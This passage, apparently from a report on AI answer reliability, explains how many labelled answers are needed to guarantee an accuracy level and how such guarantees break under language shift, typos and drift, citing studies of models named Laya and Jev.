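| Laya as released | 82 | 5 | 277 | 89 |

The stricter threshold is worth using only if an error does more harm than the loss of the additional answers withheld to avoid it. A related method with a similar safety margin withheld about 14 additional answers for each error it avoided with one version of Laya, and 78 to 92 with Jev.

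The number of labelled questions limits how low an error rate a user can promise. The next table shows how many answers the user must check to support a promise with 95% confidence, depending on how many of those answers are wrong.

| Promised accuracy | None wrong | One wrong | Two wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

These are counts of answered questions, so a system that answers 50% of questions needs about twice as many in total. Guaranteeing accuracy separately for yes and no answers requires a separate count for each. Brom and Weigang tried separate thresholds for 59 kinds of request, with about 17 labelled questions for each. When the guaranteed accuracy was 99%, the obvious method fell below it in 34% to 85% of trials, and the method with a safety margin withheld every answer.

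The plain yes/no rule has no threshold to choose, but the same limit applies to its answers. In the invented test, 784 of the 880 answers that passed were right (89%), so we can say with 95% confidence that the rule's passing answers are right at least about 87% of the time.

A guarantee also holds only for questions like the labelled ones. Brom and Weigang chose a threshold for Jev on English requests and applied it to the same requests in 51 other languages. The 95% guarantee held in eight of them. Typing errors broke the guarantee in most of their tests with noisy text. Even on new requests from the same collection, Learn then Test failed in two of six cases. Scores that use the negated question may be just as fragile, since Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant remarks in a prompt could raise incoherence tenfold.

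The labelled questions should therefore come from real use, with their typos and stray remarks left in. The operator must also keep labelling a random sample of the answers the system gives. In simulated streams of requests that changed over time, Brom and Weigang found that choosing the threshold again each period met the guarantee more often when the change had made the model worse.
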